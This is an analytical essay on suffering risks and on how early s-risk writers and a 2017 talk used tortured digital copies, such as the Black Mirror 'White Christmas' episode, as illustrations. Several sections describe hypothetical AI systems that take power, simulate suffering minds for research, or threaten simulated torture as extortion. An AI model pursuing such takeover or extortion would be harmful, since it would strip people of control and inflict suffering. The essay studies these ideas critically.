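# Tortured and enslaved digital copies in suffering-focused advocacy

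## What are s-risks, and what does a tortured copy have to do with them?

An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Since about 2013, a small circle of writers and researchers has studied how such an outcome could come about and how to make it less likely. Most of them belong to or are close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good. Their subject is hard to picture because the suffering would lie in the future, perhaps the very distant future, and many of the beings who might undergo it would be unlike anything alive today. Some of the writers therefore used images that a newcomer could grasp at once, such as a copy of a human mind imprisoned or enslaved inside a computer. The best-known example is a 2017 conference talk that opened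 with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*.

### How many, and how badly

In *S-risks*, his published notes for that talk, Max Daniel sorts bad events by scope and severity. Scope is the number of individuals affected: one person, the people of a region, everyone alive, or everyone alive plus all later generations. Severity is how bad the event would be for each of them. A fatal car crash is severe but tiny in scope. A lifetime of torture with no chance of escape is just as small in scope but, Daniel suggests, arguably worse, so the scale of severity extends beyond death. His real-life example is factory farming. He assumes his audience agrees that a hen in a battery cage has a life so bad that it would be better not to bring her into existence.

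Human extinction is extreme in both scope and severity, because it would affect all future generations and remove everything valuable. Daniel considers s-risks more extreme still, because they could affect all sentient life in the universe and would replace what is good with a great deal of suffering. He describes them as roughly as severe as factory farming, with an even larger scope.

S-risks then look like an extreme kind of existential risk (x-risk), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as a risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential. Daniel introduced s-risks as a subclass of x-risks, but the fit is imperfect. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor give the counterexample of a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. There is only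 one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, so humanity has come very close to its potential, but the unhappy beings still number about a million billion times the people now alive. Althaus and Gloor call this an s-risk and not an x-risk. Conversely, an empty universe would contain no suffering, but all potential would be lost.

The difference matters in practice. Daniel points out that a disaster shelter may save humanity from extinction but does little to change how the future goes afterward. His toy example of the reverse is a guarantee that any superintelligent AI shuts down after a thousand years, which would hardly help against extinction but would prevent suffering that lasts longer than that.

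Althaus and Gloor compare working to prevent extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures, a few of them wonderful and some dreadful. Whether that work is worthwhile depends on the expected ratio of happiness to suffering, and on how much happiness one would demand to make up for a given amount of suffering, which they call a normative exchange rate. Someone whose exchange rate is a hundred to one should welcome humanity's survival if she expects a thousand units of happiness for each unit of suffering, but not if she expects ten. Some notable effective altruists had privately estimated the ratio of happiness to suffering at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor think that is far too high because things could go wrong in so many unforeseen ways, though they grant that the true ratio is plausibly well above one.

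### Putting suffering first

People who set a high exchange rate between happiness and suffering, or who refuse to set one at all, hold some version of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give priority, in varying degrees, to reducing suffering over creating happiness. In their introduction to the subject, Simon Knutsson and Magnus Vinding, who defend such views, show how little these views need to have in common. Strong negative utilitarians think morality consists only of minimising suffering. Weaker versions count happiness as a real good but generally rank it lower. Ohlsson, writing in 1979, proposed a rule that doesn't add up consequences, under which nobody may benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if it means someone else's death or unbearable suffering. Others give suffering priority in politics but leave people freer in private life.

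The philosopher Thomas Hurka raised a well-known objection to negative utilitarianism. Given a choice between no world at all and a world of billions of ecstatic people, one of whom has a brief toothache, negative utilitarianism picks no world, which Hurka finds absurd. This is a serious problem for the strong version of the view, but not for people whose concern is severe suffering, which is the usual concern in this family of views. If the toothache is replaced with a lifetime of torture, the example tests their position too, and thoughtful people disagree about which world to choose.

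A cruder charge is that such views recommend destroying the world. Knutsson and Vinding reply that many of these views include rights or duties that forbid it, and that believing nothing is positively good does not commit a person to any view about what it is right to do. They accept that the charge works as an argument against some of the views.

People don't need a suffering-focused view to worry about s-risks, since almost every moral view counts severe suffering as bad. But Daniel himself rejects the quick argument that preventing s-risks is the best thing to do because they are the worst risks. A risk can be the worst in scope and severity and still be so improbable, so hard to influence or so well covered by others that effort is better spent elsewhere. Daniel thought s-risks were not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni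 is more cautious. He thinks the very worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, and he relies more on how few people work on s-risks to make his case.

DiGiovanni also argues that people unsure which moral theory is right have reason to work against mass agony. Moral theories differ a good deal on what makes a future good but hardly at all on whether mass agony makes it bad, so this work makes sense under nearly all of them. Defenders of work to prevent extinction answer that an unsure person should above all keep humanity alive, so that later generations can work out the answer. DiGiovanni replies that later generations can correct a mistake only while they still control events. In many s-risk scenarios they have lost control, because AI systems have taken power or because settlements light-years apart can no longer coordinate.

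Both sides of that exchange assume longtermism, the view that influencing the far future for the better is a key moral priority. Critics doubt that anyone can foresee the effects of their actions that far ahead. DiGiovanni takes this doubt seriously, and his best answer is to look for near-term events that could determine which kind of world persists for a very long time.

### Minds made of software

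Most s-risk scenarios involve computers, partly because a program can run in as many copies as the hardware allows. Four ideas recur in these scenarios.

An upload, also called an emulation or a copy, is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain that would think, and perhaps feel, as that person does. If engineers scanned a retired schoolteacher's brain and ran the simulation, it would remember her pupils and her divorce, and would presumably believe it was her. Nobody can do this, though Daniel notes that researchers have drawn up a roadmap with milestones.

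Artificial sentience is a broader idea, the capacity of a non-biological system to have experiences, including suffering. The system need not resemble a person. Daniel worries that the first generation of sentient programs might be "voiceless", unable to tell anyone they were suffering, and so might suffer in huge numbers without their makers noticing.

Mind crime is Bostrom's term for moral wrong done to sentient simulations inside a computer. For example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might need to estimate its chance of meeting aliens. It could simulate alien societies in such detail that their members feel pain, then delete them once it has the estimate.

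A suffering subroutine is a component process of a larger computation that might itself suffer. The idea comes from the essayist Brian Tomasik, whom Althaus and Gloor also credit with coining the term for suffering risks. In *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), he imagines an AI that studies string theory by splitting the work among many internal "research teams", which compete for computing power. If a team's reward for a discovery is a short relief from discomfort, the research depends on suffering, though pleasant rewards might have worked roughly as well. *What are suffering subroutines*, on Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering, describes a simulated paradise whose inhabitants feel only bliss while processes inside their minds, too simple to speak up for themselves, suffer. Tomasik says he is undecided how much such simple processes matter.

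DiGiovanni sorts s-risks by what could cause them. Incidental s-risks involve suffering as a by-product of pursuing other goals, as with the paperclip maker's simulations and the research teams. In agential s-risks, an agent, such as a vengeful dictator with powerful technology, inflicts suffering on purpose. Natural s-risks, which no agent causes, would resemble the suffering of wild animals.

Whether software can suffer at all is in dispute. Daniel reports that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow artificial sentience in principle, while DiGiovanni calls the capacity of digital minds to suffer philosophically controversial. In a dialogue, Tomasik discusses a theory on which many unconscious processes in the brain compete, and consciousness consists in broadcasting the winner's content to all the others. Stan Franklin helped to build software along these lines and judged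 an early version "functionally conscious" but not "phenomenally conscious". It did the job that consciousness does, but he would not claim that it felt like anything to be the program. A reader who agrees with Franklin could hear an upload beg for mercy and still wonder whether anyone is in pain. Tomasik rejects the distinction between doing the job and having the feeling. His view makes it hard to say which systems can suffer, because news agencies and stock exchanges broadcast information too. When his partner in the dialogue asks whether they are conscious, he answers that he does not know.

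One tortured copy, like one tortured prisoner, is not an s-risk, because the suffering is extreme in severity but minimal in scope. The connection to s-risks is that anyone who can run one such copy can run a billion. The copy is also the most human of the four ideas. It has a name and a past, and unlike a suffering subroutine, it can plead.

### The organisations

The research group behind the early texts began with volunteers. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, Tomasik opened a Facebook poll on 11 July 2013 to name a new organisation that would study future suffering, which became the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page lists July 2013 as the founding month, with no spending that year and 28,422 dollars in 2014. FRI was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity.

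In 2017 EAF split up another of its projects, Sentience Politics. Two of that project's staff, Kelly Anthis and Jacy Reese, founded the Sentience Institute, a think tank that works to expand humanity's "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests people take into account. EAF gave it 60,000 dollars to start. The institute was close to FRI, and its launch announcement lists Anthis as a speaker at the same Boston conference where Daniel gave his talk for FRI. The institute began with farmed animals and has since moved towards software. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) describes surveys of how people perceive the minds and moral standing of AI systems.

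In 2019 EAF issued guidelines that advised writers, among other things, to limit graphic descriptions of future suffering. FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) on 6 March 2020. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020), its staff had found the old name confusing and grandiose, and they reserved the word "suffering" for the tagline because academics tended to associate it with charity or activism for present-day causes. CLR registered as a charity in England and Wales on 7 July 2021 (Charity Commission, *Governing document CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*) and moved its operations into that charity at the end of 2021. EAF closed in 2025. CLR now works on harmful tendencies in AI systems and on failures of cooperation between them, and its primary ethical focus is still to reduce involuntary suffering, according to its *About us* page.

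Vinding and Tobias Baumann co-founded a separate think tank, the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), in 2020. According to its *About us* page, CRS's main priority is to avoid s-risks, and its concern extends to wild animals, invertebrates and artificial beings that might be sentient. Vinding writes in *About* that he left CRS in 2026 to do independent research.

These organisations are small, their cause is unfamiliar, and they depend on donors and on the goodwill of other researchers. Some of their writers used images of tortured and enslaved copies. Did those images give people a reason to think that vast suffering could happen, or only a way to imagine it? And how did they affect the cause's reputation among the donors and researchers whose support it needed?

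## How did the first s-risk writers describe simulated suffering?

Before Daniel's talk, writers on s-risks seldom asked readers to picture a tortured human copy. Most of the victims in their texts are animals, simple learning programs or parts of larger programs, and the writers tend to list them rather than tell stories about them. Human copies appear mostly in related work outside the field, in Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligent AI and on a web forum where some people worried about their own resurrection.

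### Tomasik's animals and algorithms

*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011), the oldest of the texts, began as an answer to Rob Wiblin, who had asked for examples of futures that contain a great deal of suffering. Tomasik kept revising it until July 2019. He doubts that human values will control the future. Competition could favour hyper-efficient agents with no use for leisure or friendship, or a badly designed AI could pursue some pointless goal. He also does not expect a superintelligence to discover the moral truth and act on it, since many brilliant people know how farm animals live and eat them anyway. But his list of scenarios assumes that humans stay in charge, and he thinks settling space would multiply suffering even then.

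The list starts with the spread of wild animals, which involves no computers. Settlers might make other planets habitable and stock them with Earth's species, and some people already regard seeding the galaxy with life as a moral duty. Tomasik thinks most wild animals die painfully soon after birth, so he sees a planet with life mainly as a place where this happens.

Tomasik imagines a superintelligence that repeatedly simulates evolution on different kinds of planets to learn what aliens are likely to exist, and scientists who simulate organisms that never lived. The scientists might create decillions of simple learners (a decillion is a one followed by 33 zeros) with enough self-awareness to feel pain. An AI in conflict with a rival might also simulate wars before it acts, much as a chess program plays out moves. To be accurate, it would have to model the battles in fine detail, and Tomasik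 thinks they would then matter far more morally than the crude battles in a computer game. He also suggests gentler motives, such as simulating wilderness for its beauty or keeping simulated pets.

The next item is suffering subroutines, which an advanced AI might run throughout enormous computers built around stars because they are useful and nobody with power cares. Tomasik's last item is unforeseen cases, and he finds it plausible that one of these will account for most future suffering. None of the victims on the list is named or copied from a particular person. The fighters in the imaginary wars come closest to being human.

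The first version was grimmer than the current one. In December 2011 Tomasik described post-humans who re-create their own history, including torture chambers and death camps endured by billions, and learners that feel the terror of being eaten by a cat. A passage from March 2013 mentions sadists who might run tortured simulations. None of this remains, and the revision dates don't show when or why he removed it. Even in 2011, he wrote about crowds rather than following the fate of one prisoner. He credited the researcher Carl Shulman with the idea of suffering subroutines, though Tomasik did the most to make it known.

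Tomasik bases his case on a personal judgement, not the output of a model. He estimates a probability of about 70% that space colonisation by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it prevents, down from 75% in 2013. The estimate covers only suffering. He grants in a footnote that colonisation would plausibly increase happiness too, so a reader who gives happiness enough weight relative to suffering could accept the 70% and still favour colonisation.

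Tomasik's reasons are mostly about scale. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the suffering of animals on other planets. Tomasik likes the idea, but nobody has found such animals, and environmentalists might want their habitats left alone. Earth's animals, however, certainly exist and can spread. Life on a planet's surface captures only a tiny part of its star's energy. A civilisation that harvested the rest could run vastly more minds than biology ever supported, and total suffering would probably rise unless hardly any of those minds suffered.

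Tomasik then considers whether aliens would settle the region if humans stayed at home, and do it more cruelly. Suppose alien settlement causes 1 unit of suffering and settlement under humane human values causes 0.5. If *P* is the probability that the aliens would come, staying at home causes *P* units on average, so going is better when *P* is above 0.5. But human settlers may stop following those values along the way. If this happens with probability *Q*, and the result is as bad as alien settlement, going causes *Q* + 0.5(1 − *Q*) units on average. When *Q* is one half, that is 0.75, so *P* would have to be above 0.75, and he thinks it is hard to be that confident about aliens nobody has ever seen.

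A runaway AI might of course cause more or less suffering than an alien civilisation, and aliens might lose control to one just as humans might. Write *h* for the suffering a runaway AI would cause, and keep *Q* at one half. The threshold for *P* becomes (*h* + 0.5)/(*h* + 1). It is 0.5 if the AI causes no suffering, and it approaches 1 as the AI gets worse. Tomasik admits that the result depends on many assumptions, and he gives this as a main reason for remaining unsure whether colonisation would be good or bad. Whatever one makes of the numbers, no image of torment is holding them up. (Tomasik recommends negotiating with the enthusiasts for space rather than fighting them, partly from fear that suffering reducers could become a despised group.)

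In Brian Tomasik's 2013 dialogue for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Alice is sceptical about suffering subroutines and Brian speaks for Tomasik. Alice argues that the parts of an AI all serve the same goal, so they have no reason to compete and suffer as animals do. Brian cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that the brain itself may run on competition, because central planning works no better in a brain than in an economy. Alice later asks whether a clever enough AI would replace trial and error with exact mathematics, removing the need for anything resembling an agent. Brian doubts that specific problems with messy data have exact solutions, but admits he may just lack imagination.

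Alice also asks why a few companies run by an AI would add up to much suffering, even if each were conscious. Brian replies that a company has divisions, a division has workers and a worker's brain has rival coalitions, and that each of these might be conscious to some degree. He leaves the problem of counting them to more intelligent descendants. The two characters discuss suffering but are not in pain themselves.

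### Hell on a web forum

Readers of LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI, were more familiar with the idea of tortured human copies. When the concept of s-risks surprised some of them in 2017, Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor, pointed out that the forum had discussed such outcomes in 2012 and that searching for "hell simulations" would bring up more discussions.

Wei Dai argued in those discussions that a failed attempt to build a friendly AI could turn out worse than extinction. He thought that, in the space of possible AI designs, the ones that bring about fates worse than death cluster around the good ones. An AI with no interest in people would presumably kill them, while one that is almost right might keep them alive and get something terribly wrong. He suspected the danger was greater for an AI that extracted its values from human brains automatically than for one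 whose values programmers wrote by hand. Another participant replied that this wasn't obvious at all.

One contributor said the main reason not to sign up for cryonics, the freezing of a body at death in the hope of reviving it later, was the chance of waking up in a personal hell, perhaps after a botched revival. This scene is easy to picture partly because the person imagining it is also the victim. Tomasik, by contrast, asked his readers to care about strangers, most of them not human.

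Torture was also a stock device on the forum, usually standing for any outcome bad enough to make a decision puzzle interesting. Some members found this tiresome. One had already opened a mock monthly thread for contrived scenarios in which somebody suffers for an absurd number of years, or a shark eats a baby. One reply called the prevalence of such scenarios an obsession with things that probably won't happen, and another defended torture as a convenient stand-in for whatever people most want to avoid. A few threads aren't enough to establish what the forum as a whole thought, but some of the people closest to the subject were making fun of the image years before Daniel used it.

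LessWrong also produced an early account of how a copy might suffer without anyone intending it. *Computation Hazards*, a post from about 2012, summarizes ideas already circulating there and credits this one to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose someone asks a very powerful prediction program what a certain engineer will do if offered a contract. The easiest way to answer may be to simulate the engineer's mind. A precise enough simulation is a person, who may suffer while it runs and probably dies when the program has its answer.

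The remedy under discussion was a "nonperson predicate", a test that allows a program to run only if it is certainly not a person. A program that squares the numbers from 1 to 100 passes easily. For complicated programs, the test may be about as hard to design as a friendly AI, and it might have to simulate a person to check for one.

A commenter under the post questioned whether simulating people creates them. If every possible universe exists somewhere, the commenter argued, a simulation may only show suffering that already exists, so ending the simulation would help nobody. Anyone who accepts this argument has little reason to worry about any simulated suffering. The s-risk writers count each suffering simulation as an additional sufferer, and their numbers depend on this.

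### Mind crime

Bostrom brought the idea to a much wider public in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, a 2017 paper written by Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor at FRI, summarises his mind crime passage. In the passage, an AI trying to understand human psychology and society simulates people, puts them in various situations and destroys them afterwards. These victims are human, unlike most of Tomasik's, but the AI treats them as laboratory animals. It has no wish to hurt them, and the scenario does not depend on anyone being cruel.

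Elsewhere in the same book, Bostrom imagines an economy in which most minds are uploads that work all the time. He remarks that nobody can be sure happy workers are the most productive. If anxious or miserable uploads did better, competition would fill the world with them. To show what this might be like, he puts the reader on a steep treadmill, heart pounding and lungs gasping, with the next break, which will also be the reader's death, due in a little over 49 years. The passage ends with "You wish you had not been born," and Sotala and Gloor quote it in full.

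The treadmill image describes an enslaved copy briefly and directly, but it only conveys what the conclusion would feel like. The argument is in the sentences before it, about productivity and competition. The economist Robin Hanson agrees that uploads would spend most of their time working, but expects them to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor answer that Hanson is counting on economic pressure and well-being to coincide, and that he gives no reason to think the future will be happy if they don't. The dispute depends on which mental states make the best workers, and the treadmill image is not evidence about that.

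Althaus and Gloor, in their 2016 text for the Center on Long-Term Risk, focus more on how simulated suffering might be produced than on what it would feel like. They picture an AI that is indifferent to suffering and fills space with whatever serves its goals, including worker robots, factories, colonising equipment and supercomputers that simulate ancestral Earths for scientific purposes. Such an AI would create suffering minds if they were even slightly useful to it. They also describe a deliberate motive, in which a callous party in conflict with a compassionate one may threaten to create suffering as extortion.

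Althaus and Gloor argue that nobody has to believe in a particular scenario, each of which might seem far-fetched, because what matters is the probability that at least one of many comes true. In a made-up example with ten independent scenarios at 5% each, that probability is about 40%. They cite research in which people judged a set of alternatives less likely than a single member of the set, an error that would lead people to underestimate s-risks. As a precedent, they point to evolution, an indifferent process that produced vast misery among wild animals.

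The argument's weak point is that its scenarios are not independent. If artificial minds can't suffer, then neither can worker robots, simulated ancestors or subroutines, and these scenarios all fail together. A detailed story about one tortured copy would not fix this, and it would do little for the rest of the argument because it would focus attention on one improbable scenario out of many.

Althaus and Gloor did see the problem that such a story might solve. They suggested that people neglect s-risks partly because the victims would often be "unusual or small minds", which are less likely to evoke empathy. They also thought that dwelling on vast suffering wears people down and can lead to depression, while working towards a utopia is inspiring. They wrote a year before Daniel's talk and didn't suggest telling a story about a human victim.

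### Prisoners, slaves and game characters

The paper by Sotala and Gloor is the most systematic of these texts and has the most human victims. It is slightly late for a founding text, since the journal *Informatica* received it on 31 August 2017, after the talk. Sotala and Gloor thank Daniel, among others, for feedback.

The first s-risk writers distinguish three kinds of bad outcome. An astronomical suffering outcome meets the bare definition of an s-risk, even if only a fraction of the population suffers and everyone else is happy. In a net suffering outcome, more people lead mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the same is true of all the people who will ever live. A classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering equally, might accept either of the first two in exchange for a much happier future, but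 never the last.

Sotala and Gloor then widen Bostrom's concept of mind crime. Besides simulated human subjects of psychological experiments, they include re-runs of the whole history of life, which would repeat the suffering of wild animals, and minds that an AI mistreats, or threatens to mistreat, to blackmail others. Since simulated minds could one day be the majority of all minds, they think mind crime could lead to any of their three outcomes.

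Sotala and Gloor also ask how an AI could come to simulate suffering, and reprint an analysis that Gloor had published on his own in 2016. Designers might teach the AI to care only about humans or minds very like them, leaving everyone else in its simulations unprotected. The attempt to give it human values might fail altogether, so that it sees no reason to avoid suffering. It might be fighting an opponent who hates suffering and use the threat of it as blackmail. Or its makers might instruct it to give every living human a planet or a galaxy with no rules about what happens there. Sotala and Gloor think some of these owners would practically be guaranteed to use their property for cruelty.

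Tortured humans first appear in the s-risk literature proper in Sotala and Gloor's section on cruelty. With better technology, they write, a society might keep criminals alive indefinitely in order to torture them, or keep slaves whom sadists could injure and then heal. They also write that people might play enormous online games whose minor characters are sentient. Players today routinely kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents, so a popular game of this sort could contain far more victims than players.

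Sotala and Gloor support their argument mainly with history. Roman crowds watched gladiators die, some of them convicted criminals, and many people today want criminals to suffer severely. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo punished dissent with rituals that amounted to torture. For the broader claim that technology can spread suffering, they point to the transatlantic slave trade, which carried close to 12 million Africans into slavery, and to the 68 billion animals slaughtered for food in 2012. They also cite fiction, though the argument does not depend on it. They mention the television series *Westworld* in the text to illustrate the slave scenario, and their footnotes refer to the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas" and to stories by Harlan Ellison and others, some with a warning about disturbing imagery.

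Sotala and Gloor also discuss a more hopeful reading of history, from an essay by Ben West. He argues that people are generally "not evil, just lazy": they farm animals cruelly because it is the cheapest way to get meat, and would stop if something cheaper came along, just as machines reduced the demand for forced labour. On that view, few people would torture copies deliberately, and the main worry is suffering produced as a by-product. West grants that laziness could still lead people to fill game worlds with sentient characters. Sotala and Gloor also cite Shulman's argument that if some civilisations spent part of their resources on producing as much pleasure as possible and others on producing as much suffering as possible, even a slight general bias towards kindness could tip the total towards happiness. The victims would suffer just as much, which is why Sotala and Gloor still count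 this as an astronomical suffering outcome.

Sotala presented the paper in the Future of Life Institute interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, where he again started with the risk of an indifferent AI. He said that most humans have some empathy and would rather avoid needless suffering, but an AI might not. He mentioned simulated minds tortured for blackmail in a single sentence. The host, Lucas Perry, gave a more colourful version, in which a stranger in the street demands a million dollars and threatens otherwise to simulate 10⁴⁰ suffering minds until the universe ends. Perry offered it as an example of a risk too improbable to bother with.

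### How much depended on the tortured copy?

| Text | Who suffers | Why | Story or abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik, scenarios (2011, revised to 2019) | Wild animals, simple learners, fighters in modelled wars, subroutines | Settlement, science, planning, useful work | Abstract list |
| *Computation Hazards* (about 2012) | Simulated people, such as the engineer | Prediction | Abstract, with a one-line example |
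| Tomasik's dialogue for the Center on Long-Term Risk (2013) | Parts of an AI | Useful work | Conversation about the victims |
| Bostrom, mind crime (2014) | Simulated humans | Research | Abstract |
| Bostrom, treadmill (2014) | Uploaded workers | Productivity | Short scene with the reader as victim |
| Althaus and Gloor for the Center on Long-Term Risk (2016) | Worker robots, simulated ancestors, subroutines | Useful work, science, extortion | Abstract list |
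| Sotala and Gloor (2017) | All of these kinds, plus prisoners, slaves and game characters | The same motives, plus cruelty | Abstract, with references to fiction |

Only the treadmill scene describes suffering from the sufferer's point of view, and it takes up a few lines of a long book by someone outside the s-risk organisations. The engineer is the only copy of a particular person, but he is unnamed and his pain is a possible side effect in a forecast. The prisoners and slaves in Sotala and Gloor are closest to what Daniel showed his audience, but that paper was published after he had shown it. Tomasik, and Althaus and Gloor, could remove every human from their scenarios without changing their case for worrying about s-risks. Sotala and Gloor would lose one of several routes to disaster. On this evidence, the early writers did not rely on tortured copies to persuade readers.

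The evidence is thin, though. The seven passages are by a few people who knew each other's work. Four of the passages come from FRI's circle, and Gloor co-wrote two. At least three of the texts have changed since they were first published, so today's wording may be milder than what early readers saw, and in Tomasik's case it certainly is. Essays and journal papers are also where one would least expect a graphic story. A speaker with half an hour to explain s-risks to newcomers may have more reason to tell one.

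## How did a 2017 talk use a Black Mirror episode to introduce s-risks?

Daniel gave his talk, *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, for FRI at EA Global Boston, a 2017 conference for effective altruists. He aimed it at people new to s-risks. The talk survives in his published notes and in a transcript that includes his answers to questions. The transcript garbles some words (a white egg-shaped gadget comes out as "wide-act shaped"), and Daniel marks one passage of the notes, about futures that mix vast happiness with vast suffering, as updated in June 2019, so neither is a perfect record. The two versions make the same case but use the opening story differently.

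### Matt and Greta

In the story, people can upload human minds into virtual environments and run them on very small devices, one of which looks like a white egg. Matt's job is to get the uploads to work as virtual butlers who control their owners' smart homes. An upload called Greta refuses. To break her will, Matt speeds up time for her, so that she spends many months in solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

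Daniel tells the story in about a hundred words in the notes, which he illustrated with screenshots. He doesn't describe what the months were like for Greta or say whether she gave in. Readers of the notes know from the start that the story is fiction but learn only at the end that it comes from *Black Mirror*, whereas on stage he named the series first.

Charlie Brooker wrote the episode, a 2014 special called "White Christmas", and Daniel left out much of its detail. According to the plot summary in Black Mirror Wiki's *White Christmas*, the upload's owner is the real Greta, a rich woman so particular that she rejects toast for being slightly too brown. A copy of her own mind knows her tastes better than anyone else. Matt first puts the copy through three weeks alone, and she still refuses. He then puts her through six months, and she submits at once. Reactor's *Technology is the Worst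 Gift in Black Mirror* (2014) describes the copy's position as effectively slavery and remarks that the real Greta doesn't give her double a second thought. Since the real Greta is a satisfied customer rather than a malicious one, Daniel could have used that detail to support his point that terrible suffering doesn't require malice.

He also left out a crueller scene. In the episode, the police get a confession from a copy of a suspect named Joe. According to Black Mirror Wiki, an officer then sets the copy's time to a thousand years a minute, puts a Christmas song on a loop and leaves the device running over the holiday. Daniel doesn't explain why he chose Greta over Joe, but her story suits his case better because Matt stops once she obeys. The police already have Joe's confession, so an audience could easily conclude that only cruel people would treat his copy this way.

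### From one upload to a large population

Daniel concedes in the notes that the story is "virtually certain" not to happen, because no future that people imagine now is likely to come about in precisely that form. On stage he gives the same reason but calls the scenario only "quite unlikely". Like Althaus and Gloor a year earlier, he rests his case on a broad class of scenarios rather than any one of them. He claims that many plausible futures are like Greta's "in relevant ways", or worse, without specifying which ways are relevant.

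By Daniel's definition, Greta's treatment has the severity of an s-risk but not the scope. In the notes, he asks readers to multiply her solitary confinement by many orders of magnitude, for instance because a very large population of sentient uploads undergoes it. On stage, he made the outcome more severe by keeping Greta in confinement for the rest of her life, and widened its scope by having a large population of uploads across the universe share her fate. For people who didn't care for uploads, he suggested something like factory farming all over the galaxy instead.

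None of this makes such a future likely. Daniel told his audience that so far he had only defined a term and called attention to a possibility. He also says in the notes that the *Black Mirror* story "wasn't an s-risk".

### How many Gretas would it take?

An s-risk would have to involve vastly more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. Nobody can measure that total, but even a crude proxy shows that one upload's suffering would fall far short of it.

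Suppose Matt waits five seconds while Greta spends six months alone. Half a year is about 15.8 million seconds, so her time runs a little over three million times faster than his. (The reviewer for Reactor puts his wait at "a minute or so", which would cut the speed-up to about 263,000 without shortening her confinement.)

Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022. If each of them suffered, over a whole lifetime, as much as a person suffers in one year of Greta's confinement, the total would be 117 billion years of such suffering. A year each is not trivial, given that life expectancy at birth probably averaged only about ten years for most of human history. Each upload contributes half a year, so matching the total would take about 234 billion uploads, or roughly 29 for every person alive in 2022.

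The estimate of births is uncertain because almost no records exist for most of the human past, but it is probably not wildly wrong. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* applies two other methods to an older set of figures. One gives slightly more than 93 billion births, and the other, devised by a group of school pupils, gives more than 140 billion. Other assumptions make a much bigger difference.

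| Change to the assumptions | Uploads needed |
|---|---|
| None | 234 billion |
| 93 billion or 140 billion births instead of 117 billion | 186 billion or 280 billion |
| Each upload stays in confinement for 50 years of her own time | 2.3 billion |
| "Vastly exceeding" means a thousand times as much | 234 trillion |
| Only clock time counts, at five seconds per upload | About 740 quadrillion |

The last row matters because the calculation counts Greta's time as six months if it feels like six months to her. The philosopher Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, considers digital minds for whom a pain lasting seconds or minutes might in some sense be like one lasting many hours for us. If clock time is what counts, Greta's story is much less terrible, and it would take over three million times as many uploads to reach the same total.

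Leaving out animals makes the target too low. DiGiovanni suggests that factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in history, and cites figures that at least 10 billion land animals have been killed for meat every year since 1970. That adds up to at least 500 billion by 2020, more than four times the number of humans ever born.

With the technology in the story, though, 234 billion is more feasible than it sounds. A million egg-shaped devices, each running one upload after another for five seconds apiece, could run that many in under two weeks. At the speed the police chose for Joe, a single copy would live through 117 billion years in about 222 years. It's unclear whether that would be an s-risk. The total would be large enough, but Daniel measures scope by the number of individuals affected, and there would be only one. These calculations don't show why anyone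 would run 234 billion unwilling butlers, or that preventing this should come before other work.

### The argument Daniel rejects

Daniel describes an argument that he considers flawed: the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, s-risks are the worst risks, and so the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks. He adds that he isn't accusing anybody of having made it. He accepts that s-risks are the worst risks, at least in scope and severity, because they are defined that way. He objects to the idea that the worst risks must come first.

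That idea can be a value judgement, as some people think there is a special reason to avert the worst outcomes, whatever else may happen. Daniel leaves this reading aside. He believes a person's values can give her substantial or even decisive reasons to focus on s-risks, but he doesn't think they are enough on their own to make the argument work. Even someone who always puts the worst outcomes first would achieve nothing by working on a risk that cannot happen or that nobody can reduce.

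He thinks that without such a special reason, the premise is false on nearly any set of values, because it ignores how likely, tractable and neglected each risk is. Suppose one risk is a hundred times worse than another, but a year's work lowers its probability by one in a billion, compared with one in a million for the lesser risk. A year's work on the lesser risk then does ten times as much good.

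Greta's story can persuade a listener that an outcome would be dreadful, but it doesn't show how likely that outcome is or what anyone could do about it. A listener who wanted to work on s-risks because of Greta alone would be reasoning in much the way Daniel says people shouldn't.

Daniel based his case for taking the probability of s-risks seriously on two technologies that many of his listeners already thought possible, artificial sentience and superintelligent AI, rather than on the episode. Superintelligent AI might in turn make it possible to settle space. He warned his audience not to dismiss s-risks just because they sound absurd, and denied that he was offering a version of Pascal's wager. He argued that people who worry about extinction from AI already accept most of what an s-risk requires, so only a few more assumptions are needed.

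A few more assumptions can still make an outcome much less likely. Even if AI goes badly wrong, an s-risk requires that software can suffer, that the AI has some reason to create suffering, and that it does so on a cosmic scale. If each of these had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, an s-risk would be one eighth as likely as AI going badly wrong. Daniel says that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction from AI, but he gives no numbers, so a listener can't tell whether one eighth would fit that description.

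### Accident, usefulness and conflict

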